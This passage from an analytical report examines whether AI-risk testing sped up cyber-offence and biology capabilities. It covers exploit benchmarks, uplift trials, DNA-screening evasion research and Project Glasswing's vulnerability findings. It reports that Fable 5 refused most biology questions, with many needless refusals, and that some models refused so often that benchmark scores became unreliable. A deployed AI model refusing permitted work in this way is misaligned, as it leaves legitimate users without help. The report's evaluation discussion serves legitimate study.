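These results are consistent with the Firefox scores. An attacker can cross a poorly maintained network by combining known techniques, and planning and persistence matter a lot over dozens of steps. A general-purpose model improves at both when it improves at long programming jobs. Writing a new browser exploit is a narrower skill, and Opus 5 trails at it. On CyScenarioBench, a private test of multi-stage attacks built by the security company Irregular, Opus 5 scored between the two groups, completing 33.7% of nine challenges, compared with 24.4% for Opus 4.8 and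 47.0% for Mythos 5.

Nobody responds to alarms in the institute's ranges, so the scores are weak evidence of how models would perform against well-defended companies. The version of a model can also change the result. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on the institute's expert tasks, slightly ahead of Mythos Preview at 68.6%. It also reported that no model had completed Cooling Tower. By June the institute had tested a later version of Mythos Preview. Anthropic published the institute's finding that Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, performed about as well as its predecessor on the expert tasks and better than GPT-5.5.

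The institute thinks cyberattack skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The institute's testers are independent of the companies, which gives this view some weight. However, tests of a finished model cannot show what was in its training data, and OpenAI had already begun training models to find vulnerabilities, starting with GPT-5.3-Codex.

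### When cyber skill lags behind

Anthropic also tried to weaken the hacking ability of Opus 4.7. Anthropic reports that the model reproduced 73.1% of the flaws in CyberGym, while Epoch AI lists about 74% for its predecessor, Opus 4.6. The attempt may have cancelled out the effect of general progress, but the similar scores could have other causes, and there is no score for a version of Opus 4.7 trained without this attempt. On the Firefox test, Opus 4.7 produced a full exploit in 1.2% of trials and earned at least half marks in 35.2%, so the attempt did not remove the skill.

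Opus 4.8 then roughly doubled the share of trials with at least half marks, to 68.8%, and reproduced about 78% of the CyberGym flaws. Anthropic did not state in the Opus 4.8 card whether it had again tried to limit the model's cyber skill. If it had stopped trying, some of the gain may be a previously suppressed ability returning. If it had continued, Opus 4.8 is an artificially low baseline for Opus 5. Either way, the jump from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is a less reliable measure of general progress than it seems.

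General progress does not raise every security score. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 reproduced 52.7% of the CyberGym flaws, down from 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. Yet it found crashes in 54.5% of OSS-Fuzz targets, compared with 31.6% for the older model, and did slightly better on Firefox and ExploitBench. One possible explanation is that Anthropic kept some of the targeted training introduced with Sonnet 4.5 in Sonnet 4.6, but left it out of Sonnet 5. This is plausible because CyberGym was among the tests Anthropic used to show the effect of the earlier security work. But the OSS-Fuzz score should then have fallen too, and Anthropic tested at least one model in that comparison with older software.

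### A capability index and its trend

Individual benchmarks can mislead because models soon reach the top scores. Epoch AI therefore combined the cyber benchmarks it had collected into a single index. It adapted the method from its general capabilities index, which estimates an ability C for every model and a difficulty D for every benchmark. The expected score is 1/(1 + exp(−a(C − D))), where a describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker from stronger models. A model whose ability equals the difficulty is expected to score 50%. Fitting all the scores together puts models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks.

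Epoch AI also corrected for tasks that no model could complete as written. On CyberGym it treated 95% as the highest possible score, because some task descriptions are too vague. On ExploitGym it used 65%, after the benchmark's developers estimated that only 60–70% of the flaws allow an attacker to take control. It then drew a straight line through the results since early 2025.

Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from four tests: ExploitGym, ExploitBench, the UK institute's ranges and SCONE-bench (Anthropic's test of simulated theft from blockchain contracts). Cybench and CyberGym contributed little because the model was already close to their limits.

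The seven-month gap doesn't measure how much attention to cyber risk sped up progress, because the trend line runs through models that came out after developers had started security training. Such training could have made the trend steeper, and Epoch AI's method would not detect that. The model furthest ahead of the trend is one that Anthropic says it did not explicitly train for these skills. If GPT-5.5 inherited the vulnerability training that OpenAI began with GPT-5.3-Codex, this ranking is the opposite of what we would expect if targeted training were the main reason models beat the trend. But the two models' intervals overlap, and the models may differ greatly in size.

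The index mostly covers exploitation. For discovering flaws in source code, Epoch AI found no public benchmark on which models still had room to improve, and it was unsure how far Mythos Preview had advanced on a fixed budget. Earlier models were already good at discovery. The startup AISLE reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had presented as Mythos Preview's discoveries. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a whole program, so this is only weak evidence that the advance was modest. Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery was more that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

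### How much targeted training adds

General progress seems to be enough for a model to reach the limit of current tests of vulnerability discovery. Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 all succeeded on between 78.7% and 80.0% of OSS-Fuzz targets, differences small enough to be due to chance. Because the models differ in strength, such close scores probably mean that the test can no longer distinguish between them. Targeted training might still help them find subtler flaws, or find the same flaws more efficiently, without affecting these scores. Its effect is easier to see in weaker models, such as the open model that CyberFactory's training improved so much on CyberGym.

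Mythos 5 scored 36 percentage points higher than Opus 5 on the Firefox test of exploitation. This gap is a rough upper limit on how much targeted training contributed to Mythos 5's lead. General ability does not easily explain the gap, because Anthropic found Opus 5 comparable to Mythos 5 on many general evaluations and ahead on some. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, thinks Opus 5 is weaker at cyber offence partly because Anthropic avoided the relevant training.

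That may be right, but size is at least as good an explanation. Opus 5 costs half as much as Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with more safeguards, and cheaper models are often smaller. Mythos Preview also counts against a large role for targeted training. It scored 70.8% on the Firefox test, 18 points above Opus 5, although Anthropic says it had no explicit training for such skills either. Those 18 points are about half of the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic has not described how it trained Mythos 5, so the other half could come from security practice, two more months of general work, or both.

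The release dates allow a crude estimate of how many months targeted training could have sped up these capabilities. Mythos Preview averaged 9.9 steps on ExploitBench in April, and Opus 5, which had no deliberate cyber training, averaged 10.1 in July. If Mythos Preview owed its whole lead to targeted training, contrary to Anthropic's account, the speed-up on this test would be three and a half months. It would be longer on Firefox, where Opus 5 had not caught up by July. Several months would matter to defenders who need time to patch, but the effect is small compared with the general progress that took Anthropic's models from almost no working exploits to hundreds within a year.

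Even this estimate assumes that Opus 5 was developed independently of Mythos Preview. Anthropic may have used Mythos Preview to generate some of Opus 5's training data or in the research behind it. If so, Mythos Preview's skill would have helped Opus 5 catch up. Release dates also depend on commercial decisions and safety reviews, so they don't reliably show when a model first had a skill.

Models also differ in other ways, including their pretraining data, computing power and the software that connects them to their tools. Some tests are flawed too. On ExploitGym, the model under test also judges whether its exploits used the intended flaw. Researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google helped to develop that benchmark, so the companies know what scores well on it, although that does not mean they trained on it.

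Outsiders can rarely check what a company says about training. In its assessment of Mythos 5.1's research skills, which Anthropic reprinted, METR found an unusually large improvement on one exercise, but could say only that Anthropic had plausibly optimised training for similar tasks. Companies also have reasons to prefer one account over another. A skill that emerged by itself sounds less like something the company chose to build, while a company that sells security products gains from advertising its work for defenders. Anthropic has given both accounts, for different models, and the scores are broadly compatible with either.

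## Laboratory trials and company practice in biology

Anthropic said it had not deliberately trained Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, but it did not mention biology in its account of the model's training. In biology, risk work is harder to separate from ordinary product development, because vaccine developers need much of the knowledge that someone would need to misuse a virus, and AI companies want those developers as customers.

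### Tests with two purposes

Some of the first tests of biological risk were general science exams. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions that people cannot answer by searching the web. LAB-Bench has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on skills such as interpreting figures and working with DNA sequences, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reported that Anthropic used GPQA to judge biological capability and OpenAI used both. The companies could argue that a model that failed a biology test would be little help with a weapon, but that argument soon weakened. LAB-Bench appeared in July 2024, and by September OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on correcting laboratory instructions, close to the 79% that experts scored with internet access.

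Companies also use these exams to show customers what a model can do. In June 2026 Anthropic listed GPQA, LABBench2 and part of its predecessor, LAB-Bench, under the general capabilities of Mythos 5, separately from its assessment of weapons risk. OpenAI used LABBench2 to promote a model for drug research.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is more closely connected to risk work. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, developed it with the Center for AI Safety to measure how well models help with practical problems in virology. Each question offers four to ten statements, and the model must pick out all the true ones, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). Four statements allow 16 possible answers and ten allow 1,024, so guessing rarely works. Anthropic uses the test to help judge whether a model could assist with known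 biological weapons. Experts average about 22%, and Anthropic reports that its models now score more than twice as high, with 47% for Opus 4.8, 56% for Mythos 5 and 59% for Opus 5. Mythos Preview had already reached 57% in April, so the best score rose by only two points between April and July. That is weak evidence against heavy training on similar questions, which would probably have raised the scores faster.

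Anthropic tests for novel-weapons risk with two tasks from Dyno Therapeutics, a company that designs gene therapies. In one, the model studies measurements of RNA sequences, predicts how other sequences will score and designs new ones that should score highly. In the other, it predicts whether altered versions of a harmless virus's outer shell will assemble correctly. Gene therapies use such shells to deliver DNA, and Anthropic notes that the measurements behind this task have therapeutic relevance. The document that describes these tests also lists protein design and help with laboratory protocols as life-science capabilities.

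OpenAI reported results on what appears to be the same RNA task, as evidence of usefulness. Both companies compared their models with 57 people Dyno had already assessed.

| Test | Use in assessing risk | Use in showing usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Anthropic and OpenAI | Anthropic |
| LAB-Bench or LABBench2 | OpenAI | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Dyno's RNA task | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Viral-shell prediction | Anthropic | Relevant to gene therapy |
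| Protein design and laboratory protocols | Similar skills appear in other risk tests | Anthropic |

This overlap makes it hard to blame risk testing for progress in biology. Dyno had been giving people its RNA task since 2018, and a company that wants to sell to drug developers has a commercial reason to raise its model's score on that task. VCT is more likely to be a test that would not exist without concern about misuse. But a developer that wanted to train for VCT would have to write its own questions, because SecureBio has not published the answers.

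The Dyno tasks show how biology can gain a fast automatic check. Once a laboratory has measured thousands of sequences, a computer can score a model's predictions immediately. A developer with its own measurements could use them as a training reward. Anthropic would struggle to do this with Dyno's measurements, because Dyno keeps the sequences unpublished and grades the answers itself.

### A measurement that improved a laboratory method

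In December 2025 OpenAI published an experiment that measured a model's ability and, in doing so, produced a better laboratory method. *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes how OpenAI worked with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, to test how far GPT-5 could improve molecular cloning, a routine procedure in which scientists join pieces of DNA and put them into bacteria to be copied.

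GPT-5 proposed eight to ten variations of the joining step at a time. Scientists tested them and gave the best results back to the model, which proposed the next batch. They tested 44 variations over five rounds. They also tested 13 changes to the step that puts the DNA into bacteria, which the model proposed in a single round. The prompts were standardised and the scientists offered no ideas of their own, so OpenAI could attribute the improvements to the model.

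The best joining method was 2.6 times as efficient as the standard one, and the best change to the second step brought a 36-fold gain. Together they produced 79 times as many correct copies from the same amount of DNA. Most of the gain therefore came from one round of suggestions about the second, simpler step rather than from the repeated learning that made the experiment unusual. The scientists first tested each variation only once, and many of the promising ones did less well when retested. The final figures come from three independent repetitions.

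OpenAI and Red Queen Bio used a harmless experimental system and kept the task narrow. OpenAI said the findings would inform its safeguards and its assessment of biological risk. It also presented the work as part of its programme to accelerate science and opened the announcement with the benefits for researchers.

The experiment produced an improved procedure, which OpenAI published. GPT-5 itself did not become more skilled in any lasting way, because the scientists gave it the results through prompts, which leave a model's parameters unchanged. The procedure's practical value is uncertain. OpenAI expected most laboratories to keep using the simpler standard method for joining DNA, and the gains were specific to its set-up. However, the change to the second step works with bacteria that laboratories can buy ready-made.

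A developer could use the same setup to train a model, since the number of correct copies is a clear reward. The slow pace of the experiments would be a serious obstacle. Each round took one or two days, and at ten variations a day, the 64,000 attempts in the earlier example would take more than 17 years. A larger laboratory could run many experiments at once, but it would have to pay for materials and equipment each time. Better cloning also has commercial value, so OpenAI might well have run a similar study even if it had no concern about misuse.

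### Trials with people

An uplift trial compares people who have an AI system with people who do not. Researchers use "uplift" for both harmful and beneficial skills. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word as a main label because it implies an improvement that the evidence may not support.

The largest trial in a physical laboratory found no significant improvement from AI access on its main measure. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience for Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked for eight weeks on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from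 a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They received safety training but no instruction in the techniques.

Three of the tasks formed the core of the process. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. With only nine successes, the trial could not rule out that AI had more than doubled the success rate or had cut it to a quarter.

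Other measures favoured AI slightly. The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8%, against 55.3% of the internet group) and about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Using a statistical model that combined the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

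Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Watching someone handle cells may teach more than a written explanation does. Novices also had trouble getting good answers from the models or recognising bad ones, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image.

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect on computer-based problems. Their 57 novices worked on eight sets of tasks, including VCT and part of LAB-Bench, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and outperformed experts on three of the four tests with an expert comparison. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cited the result as a sign that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

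The figures of 4.16 and 1.4 are not directly comparable, since the first measures accuracy on questions and the second measures success at practical tasks. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants also had experience of testing AI models, which may have helped them. Still, the two trials used many of the same models from 2025, so the difference in results is probably due more to the tasks than to the AI.

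Companies have run smaller trials, and *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares several of them. In one trial, the reported uplift was 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials of this kind contributed to its decision to protect Opus 4 more strictly.

| Trial | Participants | Work | Result |
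|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Eight weeks in a laboratory | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 experts | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks | No significant uplift from Claude 3 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 people | Laboratory work | No evidence of uplift |
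| Anthropic, Mythos 5, 2026 | 6 biologists, each with an AI expert | Planning a defence against a crop disease | Two of three generalist teams beat every specialist team |

Anthropic's strongest single sign that Mythos 5 might help create novel weapons came from the crop exercise, which was meant to represent beneficial research. The teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three teams included plant-disease specialists and three included general microbiologists. Independent experts estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

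If generalists and specialists were equally good, generalists would take the top two places among six teams by chance one time in five. The exercise therefore can't show that generalists were better, but the result is surprising if one would normally expect specialists to win. The exercise had no teams without AI to confirm that expectation. In a separate trial, five teams used the model to plan catastrophic biological scenarios and mostly reported moderate to high uplift, but all their plans had critical gaps.

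Newer developers have started to run such trials too. Reflection compared how much its Beam model and the rival Kimi K3 helped novices in a planning exercise. *Beam Model Technical Report* concludes that neither model offers material uplift, but acknowledges a small sample and a significant outlier. A trial with such data can miss a real effect. Reflection has begun trials in real laboratories for more capable models.

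### Why trials with people give little to train on

Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial spent roughly 22,600 hours in the laboratory, and nine of them completed the core tasks. A developer that needs thousands of successes to train a model could not collect them from trials like this one. By contrast, ExploitBench, the test of browser exploits, usually grades an attempt within seconds.

The results would also be hard to use as a reward for training a model. A participant might fail because the model gave bad advice, because they ignored good advice, or because their hands were unsteady. Participants in the AI group could switch between models from three companies, so it would often be unclear which model had affected the result. In an automatic test, the score depends only on the model's answer.

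Developers can still learn from trials what to improve. Hong and colleagues found that models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials for cloning. A developer could respond by writing an automatic test of that skill to help improve it. Two months after the trial appeared, OpenAI reported that its new life-science model had improved most on a test of this skill, a LABBench2 task that requires designing the DNA and materials for cloning. Nothing suggests that the trial prompted this, and cloning is common enough in commercial laboratories to explain OpenAI's interest.

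Zhang and colleagues' trial is closer to a training exercise because its tasks have fixed answers that a computer can check. Developers could train a model on similar tasks without human participants, and the hours spent observing novices would add little to the training.

### Repairing the screening of DNA orders

Attention to misuse can also improve a defence without improving the models. Many companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether the requested sequence encodes a dangerous protein. In 2025 Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI protein-design tools could be used to evade these checks. They used openly available tools to redesign 72 proteins of concern so that the software would be less likely to detect the sequences but the proteins might still work. They worked entirely on computers and did not make the proteins.

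The researchers tested four screening programs, one of which missed more than three-quarters of the redesigned sequences. After they worked with the developers on repairs, the programs detected an average of about 97% of the sequences judged most likely to keep their original function. These figures don't measure the improvement exactly, because the first is for the weakest program and the second is an average that covers only those sequences.

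Wittmann and colleagues fixed the software before publishing, much as a security researcher reports a flaw before describing it in public. They also left the sensitive data and methods out of the open paper, and an independent biosecurity organisation decides who may see them. The protein-design tools already existed, so the project did not make them more capable. Potential attackers could learn from the paper that a weakness had existed, but the fix had already removed most of the benefit of knowing.

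Anthropic tests its models on a related skill, designing DNA that screening would miss. A computer scores parts of the test, so it could in principle serve as a training reward for evasion, which is a good reason to keep it private. Anthropic doubts that differences in the scores would carry over to real DNA orders.

### Life-science models and who may use them

The main life-science products of 2026 look like responses to commercial demand. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced a model built for biology and drug discovery. Early customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, and three consulting firms were advising on its use. By September, eligible organisations worldwide could apply for access, with published prices taking effect in October.

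OpenAI's specialised training seems to have added only a little to what its general models could already do. The company's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* compares an updated GPT‑Rosalind with GPT-5.5, the general model whose abilities it builds on.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Updated GPT-Rosalind |
|---|---|---|
| Medicinal chemistry | 25.1% | 27.5% |
| Genomics and quantitative biology | 20.4% | 21.6% |
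| Help with real laboratory protocols | 55.8% | 63.2% |

OpenAI created all three tests, the last from private laboratory data, and uses such tests to guide further improvement. The largest gain was in help with laboratory protocols, the kind of practical work that Hong and colleagues' trial examined. This is also where more skill would matter most to someone trying to misuse biology. OpenAI appears to have pursued this improvement because scientists wanted it.

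OpenAI later cited concern about biological threats as a reason to give more people access to the model. In May, it started Rosalind Biodefense, which pays for trusted developers to use the model on projects such as early detection of outbreaks. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* calls this "defensive acceleration", the phrase Vitalik Buterin had used for technology that favours defence. The partners include CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines, and a US national laboratory that works on medical countermeasures. The model had already been available for a month, so biodefence cannot have been the main reason for its first release, but it may influence how OpenAI develops later versions.

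Anthropic's products also began with ordinary scientific work. The company's *Claude for life sciences* describes connections to laboratory notebooks and research databases. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic launches Claude Science for pharma researchers* describes Anthropic as a competitor of OpenAI and Google, which have both launched tools for life-science researchers. Biologists were already widely using Google's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, before any leading developer published a policy on catastrophic risk.

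Risk work has had a clearer effect on who can use these skills. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it blocked almost all questions about biology and passed them to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company accepted many needless refusals so that it could release the model sooner for other uses. An update in August reduced biology-related refusals by about 85%, mostly for health and education. Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules to Opus 5, which made it unusable for professional drug development. Anthropic was trying to attract customers in that field, so revenue was probably not its only motive.

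Opus 5 is not obviously a weak substitute, since it scored slightly higher on VCT and on protein design than Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5. Anthropic nevertheless considers it less useful for developing novel weapons, partly because of a 24-hour test in which models planned a protein-design project by themselves. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs requested. One run of Opus 5 delivered 17, and another delivered none after the model became stuck checking its own work. With so few runs, the difference could partly be luck. The protein had to attach to one muscle-regulating protein and ignore a near-identical one, so a task much like drug research again helped Anthropic judge how useful a model would be for weapons.

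Anthropic is gradually opening access to its strongest models. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that Mythos 5.1 was available only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences. The company has since introduced a verification programme that gives life-science professionals less restrictive versions of its models. It is also working with the US government on access to Mythos-class models, and Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reports that the first participants have enrolled. Biologists and chemists outside such programmes remain limited to Opus models.

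Like a delayed release, these programmes slow the spread of biological skill more than its development. Filtering the training data, as Evo 2's developers did, is meant to keep the model from acquiring the skill.

### How biology differs from cyber security

Slow feedback makes it harder to train models in biology than in hacking, and also harder to evaluate them. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic could not test the model's biological designs, so it had to rely on experts' opinions of them. Experts may approve a plausible plan that would fail, so training a model on their approval would teach it to write persuasive plans, whether or not they would work.

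New automatic tests also seem to appear more slowly in biology than in hacking. Anthropic added two hacking benchmarks for Opus 5 in July. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Mythos 5.1, found no automatic test for novel weapons that Anthropic had introduced since May. If attention to a risk produces capability mainly through automatic tests, the effect should have been smaller in biology.

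Causing biological harm also takes physical work, even with a skilled model's help. Hong and colleagues gave participants materials and equipment, but few finished the core tasks. A person with a stolen password and a good hacking model faces far fewer obstacles.

Developers nonetheless withhold biological skills more readily than cybersecurity skills, which makes sense because biological defences take longer to develop. Software maintainers can sometimes release a patch within hours of learning about a flaw, while CEPI's ambitious target for a new vaccine is 100 days. Giving everyone a tool that finds software flaws may therefore help defenders enough to justify the risk. Anthropic lets all users of Opus 5 search source code for vulnerabilities, but it does not give most professional biologists access to its most capable models. Refusals also make the risk harder for outsiders to measure.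 *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biological tasks for AI agents, marks some models' scores as unreliable because the models refused so often.

The contrast is weaker for biology done entirely on a computer. Predicting how a sequence will behave resembles a programming task once someone has collected the measurements, and Anthropic finds that Opus 5 does best on well-defined biological work that it can check. Laboratory robots could extend this to experiments. Red Queen Bio and a partner built one that carried out a cloning procedure from written instructions. The robot reproduced 89% of the relative improvement that human scientists achieved with one of GPT-5's early suggestions, although it produced only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies. A company with many such robots could give a model practice in laboratory biology faster than any trial with human participants could.

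## Observation in use: AI for cyber defence and its effect on attackers

Defenders have used AI on real software long enough to leave a record. Software companies publish many of the flaws they repair, and security firms track which of these attackers use. The record is messy, partly because much of it comes from companies that sell AI models or protection against them.

### The programmes and their money

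In the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, the US military research agency DARPA paid teams to build systems that find and patch flaws without human help. DARPA (2024) put the total prize fund at $29.5 million. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs to check how many the systems caught. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams together found 37% of the planted flaws at the semifinal in August 2024. At the final a year later, they found 86% (54 of 63) and patched 43 of them. A patch took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152. The teams also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied 11 patches for them.

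DARPA's contest was meant to speed up a dual-use skill. To compete in the final, teams had to agree to release their systems, and four of the seven did so as soon as it ended, which means attackers can download them too. The scoring favoured fast patching, which probably led teams to put some of their effort into repair. It is unclear how much of the year's improvement came from DARPA's funding, since the teams relied on commercial models that were getting better anyway. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits for their models.

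Google built an AI agent, Big Sleep, to search for unknown software flaws. In July 2025 the company reported that its analysts had seen signs that attackers were preparing to use an unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Big Sleep found the flaw, and Google said this had stopped the attack before it began. Few other cases show so directly that AI stopped attackers from using a flaw they already knew about.

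Companies then began to spend far more. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, giving about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview and committing $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in June, from industries such as power, water and health care. OpenAI had offered $10 million in credits in February. In September, its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, which the company wants defenders to use within six months. These sums probably overstate the cost to the companies, because a credit costs its issuer less than its face value and may win a customer.

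### How much of the rise came from better models?

Organisations with early access found many more flaws than before. Epoch AI counted publicly recorded serious flaws at 21 organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and its partners had found over ten thousand serious flaws in important software. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, usually finds five to ten flaws in its products each month, but it found 75 with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026).

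Epoch AI points out that more spending may explain part of this. Glasswing paid for much searching that would not otherwise have happened, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget.

Firefox's security fixes offer a rough way to separate the two causes. 80,000 Hours' *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* lists 25 fixes in January and 423 in April. In between, Mozilla averaged about 65 a month using new search software and an older model, Opus 4.6. The software and older model therefore raised the monthly total to about two and a half times January's. Mythos Preview then had a much larger effect, accounting for 271 of April's fixes. Even without those, April's total would have been six times January's, so Mozilla was presumably searching harder as well.

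The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program that several AI tools had already scanned, saw much less benefit. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in it. Garfinkel and Dafoe's theory predicts roughly this result for software that defenders have searched thoroughly.

### More recorded flaws, and somewhat more exploited ones

The discoveries soon showed up in public counts of software flaws. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reported that VulnCheck, a company that sells data on such flaws, had counted 100,222 new ones by 13 November. A separate tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. In July, APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) cited a forecast of roughly 66,000 for the year. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to AI-assisted searching. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) credits Anthropic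 directly with only 442 flaws, about 0.5% of the total at the time.

According to VulnCheck, attackers exploit a steady share of recorded flaws, about 1.4%. If that share holds while the number of recorded flaws doubles, the number of exploited flaws doubles too. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year, 10% more than in the previous six months, while new records rose 45%. If the share stayed at 1.4% until mid-November, attackers exploited about 900 more in the following four and a half months. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports slower growth by another count, with additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rising 37% over one year while recorded flaws rose 105%.

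The percentage is also a poor measure of danger. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, doesn't divide the number of exploited flaws by the number of known flaws, partly because more organisations can now issue official records, which inflates the number of known flaws without affecting attacks. Attackers can also begin exploiting a flaw months or years after it becomes public, so this year's discoveries may be exploited later.

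Still, most of the flaws found with AI have not been useful to attackers so far. Garrity checked 1,061 of these flaws against VulnCheck's records and found that attackers had used 14 (1.3%), about the same proportion as for other flaws. Microsoft published 1,415 security notices in its October release, compared with about 100 a month before June, and attackers had already exploited only one of the flaws in that release.

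There is some evidence that attackers have become faster. The median time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. A surge in new flaws may explain part of the fall, because it means that a larger share of the flaws available to attackers are recent. The number exploited within a month of publication hardly changed, at around 200 per half-year. The share exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%. Garfinkel and Dafoe's theory predicts an early rise in attacks using unknown flaws, but these figures show no sign of one yet.

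### Repairs have not kept up

Finding flaws has become much easier than fixing them, especially for the volunteers who maintain open-source software. By May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Most had received their reports only recently, but the backlog then grew. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that VulnCheck's November review counted 217 of Anthropic's findings marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers.

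| Programme | Flaws | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge final, August 2025 | 63 planted | 43 | 68% |
| Glasswing, open source, May 2026 | 530 serious ones reported | 75 | 14% |
| Glasswing, public ledger, November 2026 | 5,083 reported or fixed | 217 | 4% |
| Glasswing, Anthropic's late-November figures | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| OpenAI's open-source programme | 858 | 143 | 17% |

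The late-November figures come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The public ledger has lagged behind Anthropic's other counts since at least September, when Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 202 fixes in the ledger and 421 on Anthropic's own dashboard. The true share for open source is therefore probably closer to 12% than 4%. OpenAI's programme differs somewhat because OpenAI also wrote patches for maintainers to review, and they had accepted 143 of the 263.

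VulnCheck also compared the 217 fixes with all 37,966 of Anthropic's findings and called the result a staggering failure. That comparison is unfair, because nobody had yet checked or reported most of those findings. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that outside reviewers had examined 6,376 of them. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that the ledger leaves out whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products.

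Companies that fix their own code do much better than projects that rely on volunteers. Anthropic's customers used a scanning product based on Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, and Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. The company attributes the difference largely to the extra work volunteers face, since they must handle reports from strangers and coordinate each release. AI has therefore helped defenders most where they already had spare engineers.

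Many of the unrepaired flaws may be less serious than they first appeared. Among the flaws for which Garrity could compare Claude's rating with the maintainers', Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. This weakens the claim that Glasswing found ten thousand serious flaws, at least for open source. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier was also suspicious of the early results, objecting that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic would not release the details.

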